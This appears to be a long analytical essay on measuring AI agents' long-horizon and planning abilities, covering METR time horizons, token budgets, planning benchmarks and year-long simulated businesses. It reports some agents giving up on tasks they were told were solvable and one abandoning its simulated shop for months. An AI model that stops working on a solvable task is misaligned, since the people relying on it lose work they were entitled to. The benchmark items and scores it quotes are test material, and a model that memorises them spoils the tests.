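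In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based on wider evidence, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In the runs, the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended task, chose poor measures of success.

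METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

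The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%. The trend itself could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are.

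A horizon of a working week also applies only to tasks of the kind METR uses. Most are self-contained, with precise instructions and a result that a program can check. In the 2025 paper, models performed much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. The November update includes some work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

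*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader objection, based on data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR figures in this comparison are extrapolated from the models' scores on another index, which may account for some of the gap. But extrapolation seems unlikely to explain all of a 33-fold difference, and the gap is consistent with METR's own findings on messy tasks.

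### Token budgets

A model's measured horizon also depends on how much computing the tester allows. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports 80% horizons for the same models on the same set of narrow cybersecurity tasks at a range of token budgets. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14.

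A low token budget affects long tasks most. AISI examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own. The tokens needed rose with human working time as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. With a fixed budget, an agent may get a full attempt at every short task but run out halfway through the long ones. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens might have concluded that none of the models could complete an attack of that length.

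The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

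Some of the improvement probably comes from better management of long tasks. In March 2026, AISI wrote that many earlier models had stopped improving after a modest number of tokens because they lost track of the state of the task, failed to recover from mistakes and struggled to plan far ahead. It said more recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. However, a tester can also use a large budget for several separate attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. An agent with a 25% chance per attempt would succeed 68% of the time with four attempts, without planning any better.

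More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suspects that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and smaller where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. In the office move, much of the feedback is late. For example, the agent cannot find out until day eight whether the internet provider has kept its promise, however many tokens it uses before then.

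### The compounding calculation

A simple calculation suggests that skill on short tasks should carry over badly to long ones. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, every step has to be right, and the agent never repairs a mistake. If errors are independent, so that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, then

chance of finishing = p^n.

An agent that is 99% reliable on each step would finish a 318-step task about 4% of the time, and raising its reliability to 99.9% per step would increase that to about 73%.

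| Reliability per step | 30 steps | 90 steps | 318 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 40% | 4% | Almost never |
| 99.9% | 97% | 91% | 73% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 74% |

A test of single steps would barely distinguish the first two agents, which would score 99% and 99.9%. On a task of 318 steps, the 99% agent almost always fails, while the 99.9% agent usually succeeds. The formula also implies that small gains in reliability can make much longer tasks feasible, since cutting the error rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many steps for the same chance of success. A rapidly growing horizon may therefore mean only that agents make fewer slips, not that they have become much better planners.

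The assumption that agents never repair a mistake is plainly false. Agents run tests, read error messages and try again. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of errors, never rejects correct work, and gives the agent one more try. A step that succeeds 99% of the time on the first try then has an overall reliability of

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9989,

which raises the chance of finishing 318 steps from 4% to about 71%. If the check catches only half of the errors, the chance is about 20%. For an agent that works in long sequences, noticing its mistakes can matter as much as making few of them.

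*Co-Sight Harness* (2026) sets out the same reasoning for business agents, with a check at each step and limited rework. In a test on 120 cases, the system's external controls raised the share of runs that finished without human help from 50% to 100%, with the same underlying model. Finishing did not guarantee good work, though, since the agents found 78% of the items they should have found in the requirements-analysis stage, just short of the 80% target. The paper treats its formula for checks and rework as an upper bound because the formula assumes that errors are independent.

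That assumption fails in two directions. One mistake can cause others, as when an error in the seating plan makes the cabling order wrong even though the agent does the rest of the order perfectly. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, cites research in which execution errors accumulated over long runs although the agents seemed strong on short ones. Its programs therefore check each subtask so that testers can see where a run began to go wrong.

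In the opposite departure, failures cluster in particular tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was about half. If each attempt had been a fair coin toss, six attempts per task would all have succeeded on fewer than 2% of tasks and all have failed on fewer than 2%. So whether GPT-5 succeeded depended largely on the task. It may have lacked knowledge or a technique that some tasks needed, in which case making fewer random slips would not have helped on those tasks.

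The shape of METR's curve also suggests that the task set mixes easy and hard tasks at every length. If GPT-5 ran the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of human work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 9% success rate on eight-hour tasks. The fitted curve gives 25 minutes and 26%. GPT-5 therefore failed more of the short tasks than a constant risk predicts and apparently completed more of the long ones, as expected with such a mix. The 26% deserves less weight than the 25 minutes, because a logistic curve falls slowly at the far end regardless of the data there.

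The compounding calculation is a useful warning that a high score on short tasks guarantees little about performance on long ones. It is a poor forecast for a particular agent, because nobody can observe a single "reliability per step" and a mistake does much more harm at some steps than at others. Measuring how much ability an agent loses on long tasks requires testing it on the same work in both short and long settings.

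### HandsOffBench: the same subtasks, alone and inside a project

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), published in December, is a direct test of this kind. It has 32 everyday projects from people with varied backgrounds, set in a simulated world with 70 web applications, 194 services that keep their state, and tools for running code. Each project has several subtasks, and later ones depend on decisions, calculations and files from earlier ones. A run can take thousands of steps. At the end, programs inspect the state of the world and graders apply rubrics to the agent's files, with an average of 195 criteria per project.

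The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness completed a whole project.

The fact that no project was finished adds less to the subtask results than it seems to. An agent that completes 38.5% of subtasks would complete five in a row less than 1% of the time if its successes were independent, so it would most likely finish none of the 32 projects. Subtasks are also scored strictly, since each counts as complete only if every criterion is met. If a project had ten subtasks, each would have about 20 criteria, and an agent that met 95% of them independently would complete only 36% of the subtasks, even though much of its work could be good. This effect may explain some of the gap between long and short tasks on any benchmark, because longer tasks tend to have more requirements and an agent must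 meet all of them to get credit under binary scoring.

Chua's other comparison avoids that problem. Agents attempted some of the subtasks both alone and within complete projects, scored by the same criteria, and did substantially worse within the projects. The number of requirements was the same, so the surrounding project must have caused the drop. This is stronger evidence than lower completion rates on longer tasks, such as those in OSWorld 2.0, because longer tasks may also contain harder steps.

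The result has several possible explanations. An earlier subtask may have produced a wrong figure, which the agent then used correctly. The agent may have lost an instruction when its harness summarised a long history, or used too much of its budget before it reached the subtask. It may also have planned badly, for instance by making an early choice that left it no good options later. The improvement of seven percentage points with a fuller harness suggests that memory and tools account for some of the failures, but it leaves most of them unexplained. Testers could narrow down the causes by replacing the agent's earlier results with correct ones partway through a project. If the later subtasks then went as well as they do in isolation, inherited errors would be the main cause.

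### Length and planning

An agent is more likely to need a plan on a long task, but some long tasks can be done without one. In METR's example of debugging, the work is long and each step depends on earlier ones, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the previous attempts. Nobody could have listed those problems in advance, so an agent could do very well without a plan if it remembered what it had tried, persisted, changed course when necessary, and always chose a sensible next step.

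When mistakes are easy to undo, an agent can make up for weak planning by checking and repairing its work. This is mostly true of software, and most of the evidence on long horizons comes from software and cybersecurity. Checking and repairing would fail in the office move, where the agent has to book an internet line on the first day, a week before anyone will use it. If it learns of the provider's notice period only on day five, it can't go back and book earlier. A horizon of a working week in software or cybersecurity is therefore weak evidence that an agent could organise even a short job with long lead times and commitments it can't reverse.

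A short horizon is more informative, because an agent that loses track of its work after two hours will not carry out a two-week plan, however good the plan is. But the short horizon may have nothing to do with planning, since frequent slips, missing knowledge or a small token budget would also produce one.

A tester could check whether planning is the problem by keeping the amount of work constant and varying only the dependencies. In one version of the office move, the suppliers might be free on any day. In another, the suppliers, prices and orders would be the same, but some suppliers would need a week's notice and others could come only after someone else had finished. Both versions would take a person about the same number of hours. If an agent managed the first but failed the second, the most likely cause would be how it scheduled the work.

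## How can planning be tested apart from carrying out the plan?

When evaluators vary the dependencies in a job, they can detect a planning problem only by its effect on the result, which also depends on execution and luck. A mistake in an order form can spoil a good plan, and an agent with no plan might still succeed by contacting movers at random until it finds one who is free on the right day.

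Retries can substantially raise an agent's completion rate even when its planning method stays the same. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. Using one fixed planning method, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 84% of the chores, and 96% with three retries.

A test of planning alone must leave out execution. The agent submits a plan, and a checker judges it.

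### PlanBench, TravelPlanner and their successors

PlanBench (Valmeekam et al., 2023) tests language models on classical planning puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. The model receives all the rules and the starting position, then writes a list of moves that a program can check. This isolates planning well, but real jobs rarely come with a complete list of rules.

TravelPlanner (2024), by Xie and colleagues, moved to everyday problems, such as planning a trip of several days within a budget. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) describes TravelPlanner's two settings. The agent has to collect information before it plans in the two-stage setting, but is given that information in the sole-planning setting and only writes the plan. An agent that does much better in the sole-planning setting probably has more trouble with searching than with planning.

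Several travel benchmarks followed, including ChinaTravel, TripTailor and TripScore. *TravelEval* (2026) found that elaborate prompting strategies helped only marginally, though it compared all four of its strategies only on GPT-4o mini, a small model.

### DeepPlanning

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier travel benchmarks for requiring plans by the day instead of by the minute, or for lacking complex constraints. Its own benchmark, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in January, has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. The agent searches a closed database and submits a timed itinerary or a filled shopping cart, but does not take the trip or complete the purchase.

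The agent has to find much of the information it needs. A shopper may not mention a clothing size or delivery address, so the agent must look them up. For a trip, it has to check how long each transfer takes, whether a museum is open that day, and whether the flight still has four seats. It also has to satisfy local constraints, such as that the hotel must have three stars and a washing machine, and constraints on the whole plan, such as the total budget.

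A shopping example shows why constraints on the whole plan are harder. Suppose a customer wants a jacket, shoes and a backpack, all with good ratings, for at most $250. The cheapest suitable jacket costs $110. Only one pair of shoes and one backpack qualify, at $90 and $65. Each choice is fine by itself, but together they cost $265. The shop also offers $40 off orders of $280 or more. A $130 jacket brings the total to $285, and the discount reduces it to $245. The agent can meet the budget only by choosing the more expensive jacket, which it would not do if it simply picked the cheapest suitable option for each item.

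DeepPlanning would give the first cart a partial score of two thirds, because two of the three products are right, and a binary completion score of zero. *HGM-Dual* (October 2026), a paper on improving harnesses, uses the benchmark and separates errors in single products from errors in the whole cart, such as an exceeded budget or a coupon problem. The first cart has only whole-cart errors.

To make such answers checkable, Zhang and colleagues start from a basic trip or set of products, add the user's wishes and some hidden obstacles, and adjust the database until exactly one best solution remains. A language model turns the constraints into a request, which human experts review. Code then scores the answers. For shopping, it compares the cart with the stored answer. For travel, it checks the user's own requirements and runs 21 feasibility checks in eight groups, covering such things as opening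 hours, overlapping times and budget arithmetic. A Qwen language model first converts the itinerary into a structured form, so a conversion error could count against a good plan.

The January results, averaged over four runs, were as follows.

| Model | Travel: complete / partial score | Shopping: complete / partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 35.0% / 85.8% | 54.2% / 84.8% |
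| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 22.7% / 75.1% | 45.0% / 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without thinking | 6.7% / 63.1% | 45.8% / 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.9% / 62.4% | 51.7% / 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.4% / 42.1% | 8.6% / 58.6% |

These models date from late 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what the current leaders can do. The January shopping scores also predate version 1.1, released in March, in which Qwen (2026) corrected wrong answers in part of the shopping set. Small differences between scores deserve little weight. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) ran small models on the travel tasks and treated differences below 3.5 percentage points between two four-run averages as noise.

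Zhang and colleagues take the gap between partial scores and the completion rate as a sign that agents struggle to combine correct pieces into a coherent plan. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because strict scoring also lowers the completion rate, as it does in HandsOffBench. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the groups of feasibility checks and met all of the user's requirements in 83.3% of cases. If its failures were independent, it would produce a faultless itinerary about 31% of the time, slightly less than the 35% it achieved.

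The error analysis is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues annotated 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common errors were failures to optimise the whole plan, with 101 in 80 travel runs and 52 in 60 shopping runs (a run could contain several errors). Some of these were serious, such as overlapping appointments, but the category also includes choosing the same type of restaurant too often.

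Thinking before acting helped Claude Opus 4.5 a great deal on DeepPlanning's travel tasks but not at all on its shopping tasks, so "planning" may be too broad a name for what both measure. Travel scores also partly reflect how persistently a model searches. Models that searched more usually scored higher, and the amount of searching varied widely, with GPT-5.2 making about 224 tool calls per trip and Claude Opus 4.5 about 73. DeepPlanning therefore separates planning from execution but not from gathering information.

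### Agent Planning Benchmark

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also removes the search. The model receives a request and descriptions of the available tools, and nothing it writes is carried out. The benchmark, published in June, has 4,209 cases from 22 domains, some with images or video.

In 1,109 cases, the model writes a whole plan as an ordered list of tool calls, with a reason for each. In another 900, it is given the first part of a run, including what the tools returned, and proposes the next one to three actions. In 1,500 others, the available tools include two to ten that look useful but are irrelevant. In 300, a tool has just failed and a substitute is available. The last 400 cases are impossible, and the correct response is to refuse.

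A language model judges each answer. It has a reference plan but may accept a different one that would work. It gives a verdict and a grade, and checks for six types of error, which the office move can illustrate.

| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | The agent plans a renovation of the current office |
| Incomplete plan, or stopping too early | The plan never moves the computers |
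| Broken constraint | The jobs add up to $54,000 |
| Faulty logic | The computers arrive before the desks |
| Wrong use of a tool | The agent tries to order cable through the calendar |
| Hallucination | The plan relies on a discount that no supplier offered |

An answer can contain several kinds of error. When writing whole plans, each of the three leading models broke constraints more often than it made any other error, and GPT-5 did so in 16.4% of its plans. When proposing next steps, the same models made more errors of logic and tool use.

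The table below gives the main results for four of the 12 models, all of which came out in 2025 or earlier. The last four columns show how often each model correctly refused an impossible task.

| Model | Whole plans correct | Next steps correct | Contradictory request | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
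| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |

GPT-4o often proposed an acceptable next step but seldom an acceptable whole plan, while GPT-5 did almost equally well at both. The exact gap between the two scores shouldn't be given much weight, because the judge applies different standards to steps and plans. It rejects a next step for any flaw, even a vague parameter, but mainly requires that a whole plan be able to solve the task.

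Irrelevant tools reduced accuracy more for whole plans than for next steps. On matched cases, they cut GPT-5's share of correct plans from 77.3% to 55.4% and its share of correct next steps from 85.3% to 78.7%. A model writing a whole plan has many chances to pick a wrong tool and gets no feedback that might alert it to the mistake.

In the impossible tasks, models noticed open contradictions more reliably than missing facts. In one example of a missing fact, the user wants a profile to include a phrase "mentioned in our phone call". Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 19 of 100 tasks with missing information. Failing to refuse such a task is a planning failure, because the rest of the plan depends on something the agent cannot know. At work, though, the best response would usually be to ask the user for the missing information.

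### PlanBench-XL: planning among 1,665 tools

In the Agent Planning Benchmark, the model can read the description of every tool before it starts. An agent with access to a company's whole software catalogue may not be able to, because the descriptions would not fit in its context window. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 327 retail tasks built around 1,665 tools that the agent can find only by searching. Each search returns at most 30 tools, and the agent has 100 turns. The shortest solution to a task takes five to nine tool calls.

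The agent has to work out the intermediate goals itself. Suppose it needs the status of a refund and knows only the customer's name. It can search forwards for tools that accept a name. It can also search backwards by finding a tool that reports refunds, seeing that it requires an order number, and looking for another tool that supplies one. Weaker models searched almost entirely forwards. Llama 3.1 8B made about 17 forward searches for every backward one and solved no tasks. Across the ten models, those that searched backwards more often were also more accurate, although this may only mean that stronger models do both.

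Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%. In a harder version, some of the necessary tools fail or return nonsense, but at least one route to the answer remains. When the remaining route was the longest one, GPT-5.4's score fell to 11.4%.

This tests execution as well as planning, because the agent calls the tools and has to cope with the results. It still locates failures quite precisely, because the software can compare each call with every valid route and tell whether it brought the agent closer to the answer. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the model made some progress, left every valid route and never made progress again. Before 78% of the unproductive calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped, so search was usually not the obstacle. The agent tended to use whichever tool it had found most recently.

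GPT-5.4 often ended a failed run by saying it could not find the answer, although it had been told that every task was solvable. The same response would have earned it credit on the Agent Planning Benchmark's impossible tasks. A planning test needs both solvable and impossible tasks, or it will favour models that always give up or models that never do.

### Does an agent follow its written plan?

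A serious objection to all tests of written plans is that an agent may not follow the plan it writes. Oota and colleagues asked three models to write a plan and then act in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in view. On household chores, web tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark and software repairs, the agents carried out every planned step in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. For household plans of six or seven steps, the figure was 5% to 21%.

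Plan quality also seemed to matter little. On the household chores, a judge's ratings of the plans barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans averaged 2.84 out of 3 in the ordinary loop, yet it completed only 48% of the chores. When a program made it divide the work into subgoals and complete them in order, its success rate rose to 84%.

These figures have weaknesses. The program that decided whether an agent had followed its plan agreed only modestly with human annotators, who agreed no better with each other, so it is unclear what counts as following a plan. Most plans received high ratings, so the ratings varied too little to predict much. Deviating from a plan can also be the right decision, for example when the agent discovers that a supplier has closed.

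A plan can influence an agent that does not follow it closely. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent with and without a standard plan to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was especially large for DeepSeek-R1, although it had followed the plan less closely than the others. Repeating the plan every five steps improved results, while some incomplete plans led to worse results than no plan.

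The main reply to the objection is that testing planning separately helps locate the fault. Sun and colleagues argue that a low planning score points to a defect in the plan, while a high score combined with failure at the task points to the execution. The first claim is too strong if the agent ignores its plan, because the defect may then have had no effect. An experiment that changes only the plan would settle whether it did.

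Sun and colleagues had three models each write plans for 200 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, and carry them out. In another condition, Gemini 3 Pro criticised the same plans using the six error types, and the models revised them before acting. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of correct plans rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, and the average reward for the finished task rose from 0.62 to 0.69. The average rewards of the other two models rose by 0.03 and 0.07.

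Better plans therefore produced better results, but the results improved much less than the plans did. Some of the remaining failures must come from execution or from faults in the plan that the judge missed. The models also received advice from a stronger planner, so the experiment does not show that they could have found the errors themselves. An oracle condition that supplies a correct plan would give a clearer estimate of how much good planning improves results.

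### What one-shot plans leave untested

A model that writes its whole plan before starting can't learn from carrying out the early steps. Testing it this way is fair for the office move, which needs bookings made early, but less fair for debugging, where an agent that plans a few steps at a time might write poor whole plans and still do the work well.

One-shot tests also assume that the world will behave as described. The whole-plan cases in the Agent Planning Benchmark assume that every tool works, and the benchmark does not account for how likely an action is to fail. A planner therefore has no reason to prefer a reliable supplier to a cheap one, or to arrange a substitute.

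One of DeepPlanning's sample itineraries has a train arriving in Nanjing at 7:14 a.m., then allows 30 minutes to leave the station and 12 minutes to get to the hotel. Code can confirm that these times do not overlap, but the train in the database is never late. The test cannot show whether 30 minutes is enough, or what the agent would do with the rest of the day if it were not.

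## What do simulated businesses that run for months or years test?

Simulated businesses test how an agent handles the consequences of its own plans. The agent runs a shop or a small company day by day, and what it buys or neglects in one month limits what it can do in the next. DeepPlanning has no such consequences, because nobody takes the trips that agents plan in it. In a simulated business, testers can watch an agent plan, act and revise in one continuous run. The score is usually the money the agent has at the end, which is a poor guide to which of the three it did well.

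### Vending-Bench 2

Many later designs build on or criticise *Vending-Bench 2* from Andon Labs, a company that also puts agents in charge of real shops. The benchmark gives the agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco to run for a simulated year. The agent must pay $2 a day for the location, and if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends early.

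The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email and, once the goods arrive, moves them from a storage room into the machine. Sales depend on the weekday, the season, the weather and the price. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent therefore needs a second supplier before the first one fails. Only the final bank balance counts, so the agent should also run down its stock in the last weeks.

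A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output, far more than fits in a context window, so the agent has tools for notes and reminders. According to a second-hand summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent pays $100 for every million tokens it writes. If both figures are right, it could spend $6,000 to $10,000 on its own output over the year, and an agent that wrote less would have a considerable advantage.

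In September 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, these models led the benchmark.

| Model | Final balance, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 ± $1,084 |

Andon Labs observes that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Epoch AI's short benchmark description, *Vending-Bench 2*, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. Andon Labs did not get this figure by having people run the vending machine.

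### How an early mistake compounds

As an invented example, suppose the machine's stock sells out every ten days for 1.5 times its cost, the agent spends all its money on new stock, and the machine holds at most $800 worth. An agent that starts with $500 can fill the machine after about 12 days. If it loses $250 to a dishonest supplier on the first day, it needs about 29 days. After that, it earns the same $40 a day as it would have without the loss, but it stays about $680 behind.

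The size of the machine limits how much an early loss can reduce the final balance. In a business that could keep growing at the same rate, losing half the money on the first day would halve the final balance.

An agent can also run out of cash before a sound plan has time to work. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 18 models ¥100,000 and let it run up to four online shops for a simulated year. Customers' payments stay in escrow for nine days, so an agent that buys too much stock at the start has bills and no income. Two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue arrived. The other three runs did so well that GPT-5.5 still had the third-highest average.

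The final balance is a poor measure of how well an agent revises its plans, because gains and losses compound, so early decisions count much more than late ones. An agent that trusts a dishonest supplier in January and then overhauls its buying policy may finish behind one that happened to contact an honest supplier first. Testers could avoid this problem by giving every agent the same troubled business halfway through the year.

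### YC-Bench, EcoGym and MerchantBench

Early choices matter even more in *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), where the agent runs a simulated startup with $200,000, eight employees and six clients. It accepts jobs from a marketplace, assigns staff to them and advances the clock. Completing a job earns the client's trust, which can cut the work on that client's later jobs by up to half. Each completed job also slightly reduces the other clients' trust and permanently raises the pay of everyone who worked on it. An agent that settles on one or two good clients early completes jobs faster as the year goes on, while one that spreads its work around has rising wages and little or no reduction in work.

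About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts one of their jobs, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline nearly impossible to meet. No message reveals which clients these are, so the agent has to identify them from its own failures. It sees only the last 20 turns of its history, plus its notes in a permanent scratchpad.

He et al. (April 2026) ran 12 models three times each. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently finished with more than the starting $200,000, and each averaged over $1 million. Seven of the 12 lost money on average.

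*EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses three simpler businesses, so it can show whether success in one carries over to another. The agent runs a vending business, works as a freelancer who has to avoid burnout, or manages a content platform where it can take one action a day. Many of the rules are hidden, such as exactly how content quality affects the number of users.

Among 11 models from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro earned the most from vending, GPT-5 Mini earned the most from freelancing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attracted the most users in the platform test. Hu and colleagues ran the freelance and platform tests only once per model, so small differences there mean little. But GPT-5 Mini's rise from last in vending to first in freelancing is probably more than noise, so a model's performance in one simulated business seems to be a weak predictor of its performance in another.

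*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses more real data. It simulates an online shop from the records of 98,843 products on a Chinese wholesale site, including a year of actual demand for each. The agent starts with ¥2,000 in cash and a ¥1,000 deposit, can list up to 50 products, and can act every 12 simulated hours. The shop holds no stock, so it buys each product from the supplier as soon as a customer orders it, but the customer's money may not arrive until a week after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews also come late, so an agent that lists a popular but shoddy product sees the sales before the complaints.

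Eight models ran the shop in two harnesses, a minimal one called ReAct and a fuller one called Hermes, which adds tools for memory, planning and code. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, finished with an average of ¥59,460. Three people who had never sold anything online averaged ¥217,610. A simple program made ¥24,480, beating six of the 16 combinations of model and harness. It checked the shop daily, dropped products that had stopped selling, and replaced them using a market report.

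### How agents fail over a simulated year

Taking on too many jobs at once is a common mistake in YC-Bench, where employees who work on two jobs do each at half speed. Suppose each job takes the staff five days and is due seven days after the agent accepts it. If the agent accepts the second job after finishing the first, it completes them on days five and ten, both on time. If it accepts both on the first day and splits the staff between them, each takes ten days and misses its deadline.

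In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to do one task at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. It averaged seven tasks in progress and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. He et al. call this a gap between reasoning and execution, but their instructions are partly responsible. They tell agents in the prompt to run several tasks concurrently when possible, although they also explain that doing so slows the staff down. An agent that followed the first instruction too literally would lose money.

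In MerchantBench, the more common problem was that agents did less and less. Qwen3.7-Max in the minimal harness acted on 68% of its opportunities in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and took no action at 355 of the remaining 523 opportunities. Agents that stayed active could still do poorly. In the minimal harness, GPT-5.6 Sol made almost as many tool calls as the human participants but earned less than a fifth as much.

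Some agents also did not act on feedback that arrived late. After refunds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the affected products on sale, and Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky one for further observation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced the complaints to the right product and replaced it. The human participants went further and searched for a similar product from another listing, which let them keep the customers. These examples come from selected runs, so they show that the failure occurs but not how often.

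A wrong belief stored in an agent's memory can do damage for months. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing its weaker products would send more customers to the others. Demand for each product in this simulation is independent, so every removal lost sales. The agent went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days left.

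In YC-Bench, He and colleagues found that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. But GLM-5 finished with about 12 times as much money as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made notes more often, so notes help only if the agent follows them. The harness also affects results. Hu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro four kinds of memory in the vending business, and the best raised its average result from about $11,300 to $18,900. On the freelance work, one of the four made its results worse.

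### What a final balance measures

E-Commerce Bench is the most useful of these benchmarks for understanding why an agent ends with a given balance, because Fan and colleagues also scored some of the skills that affect it. In the table, a bargaining score of 0 means the agent paid the public reference price, and 100 means it paid the lowest price the supplier would accept. An agent that always takes the first offer scores 50.

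| Model | Final assets | Spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Bargaining score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 18.5% | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 3.5% | 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 16.6% | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 0.1% | 81 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money even though it sent the third-largest share of its spending to fraudulent suppliers. Most of those suppliers overcharged or delivered somewhat less than they promised, and a fast-growing business could absorb the loss. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained best and avoided nearly all fraud, but its final balance was in the middle of the ranking. Opus 4.7 would probably be the better choice for a company that wanted an agent to handle its purchasing, but a company that compared only final balances would choose the wrong model.

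Luck affects scores in more than one way. Fan and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench 2 for having language models play the suppliers, which makes the suppliers' responses unpredictable and open to manipulation. In their own benchmark, fixed rules set suppliers' prices and customers' purchases, so the same actions always have the same financial result. Qwen3.7-Max still finished its five simulated years with between ¥6,290 and ¥358,790, because it makes different choices each time. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade, one language model runs the other five firms, so a score also depends on how well the agent deals with that particular model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark.

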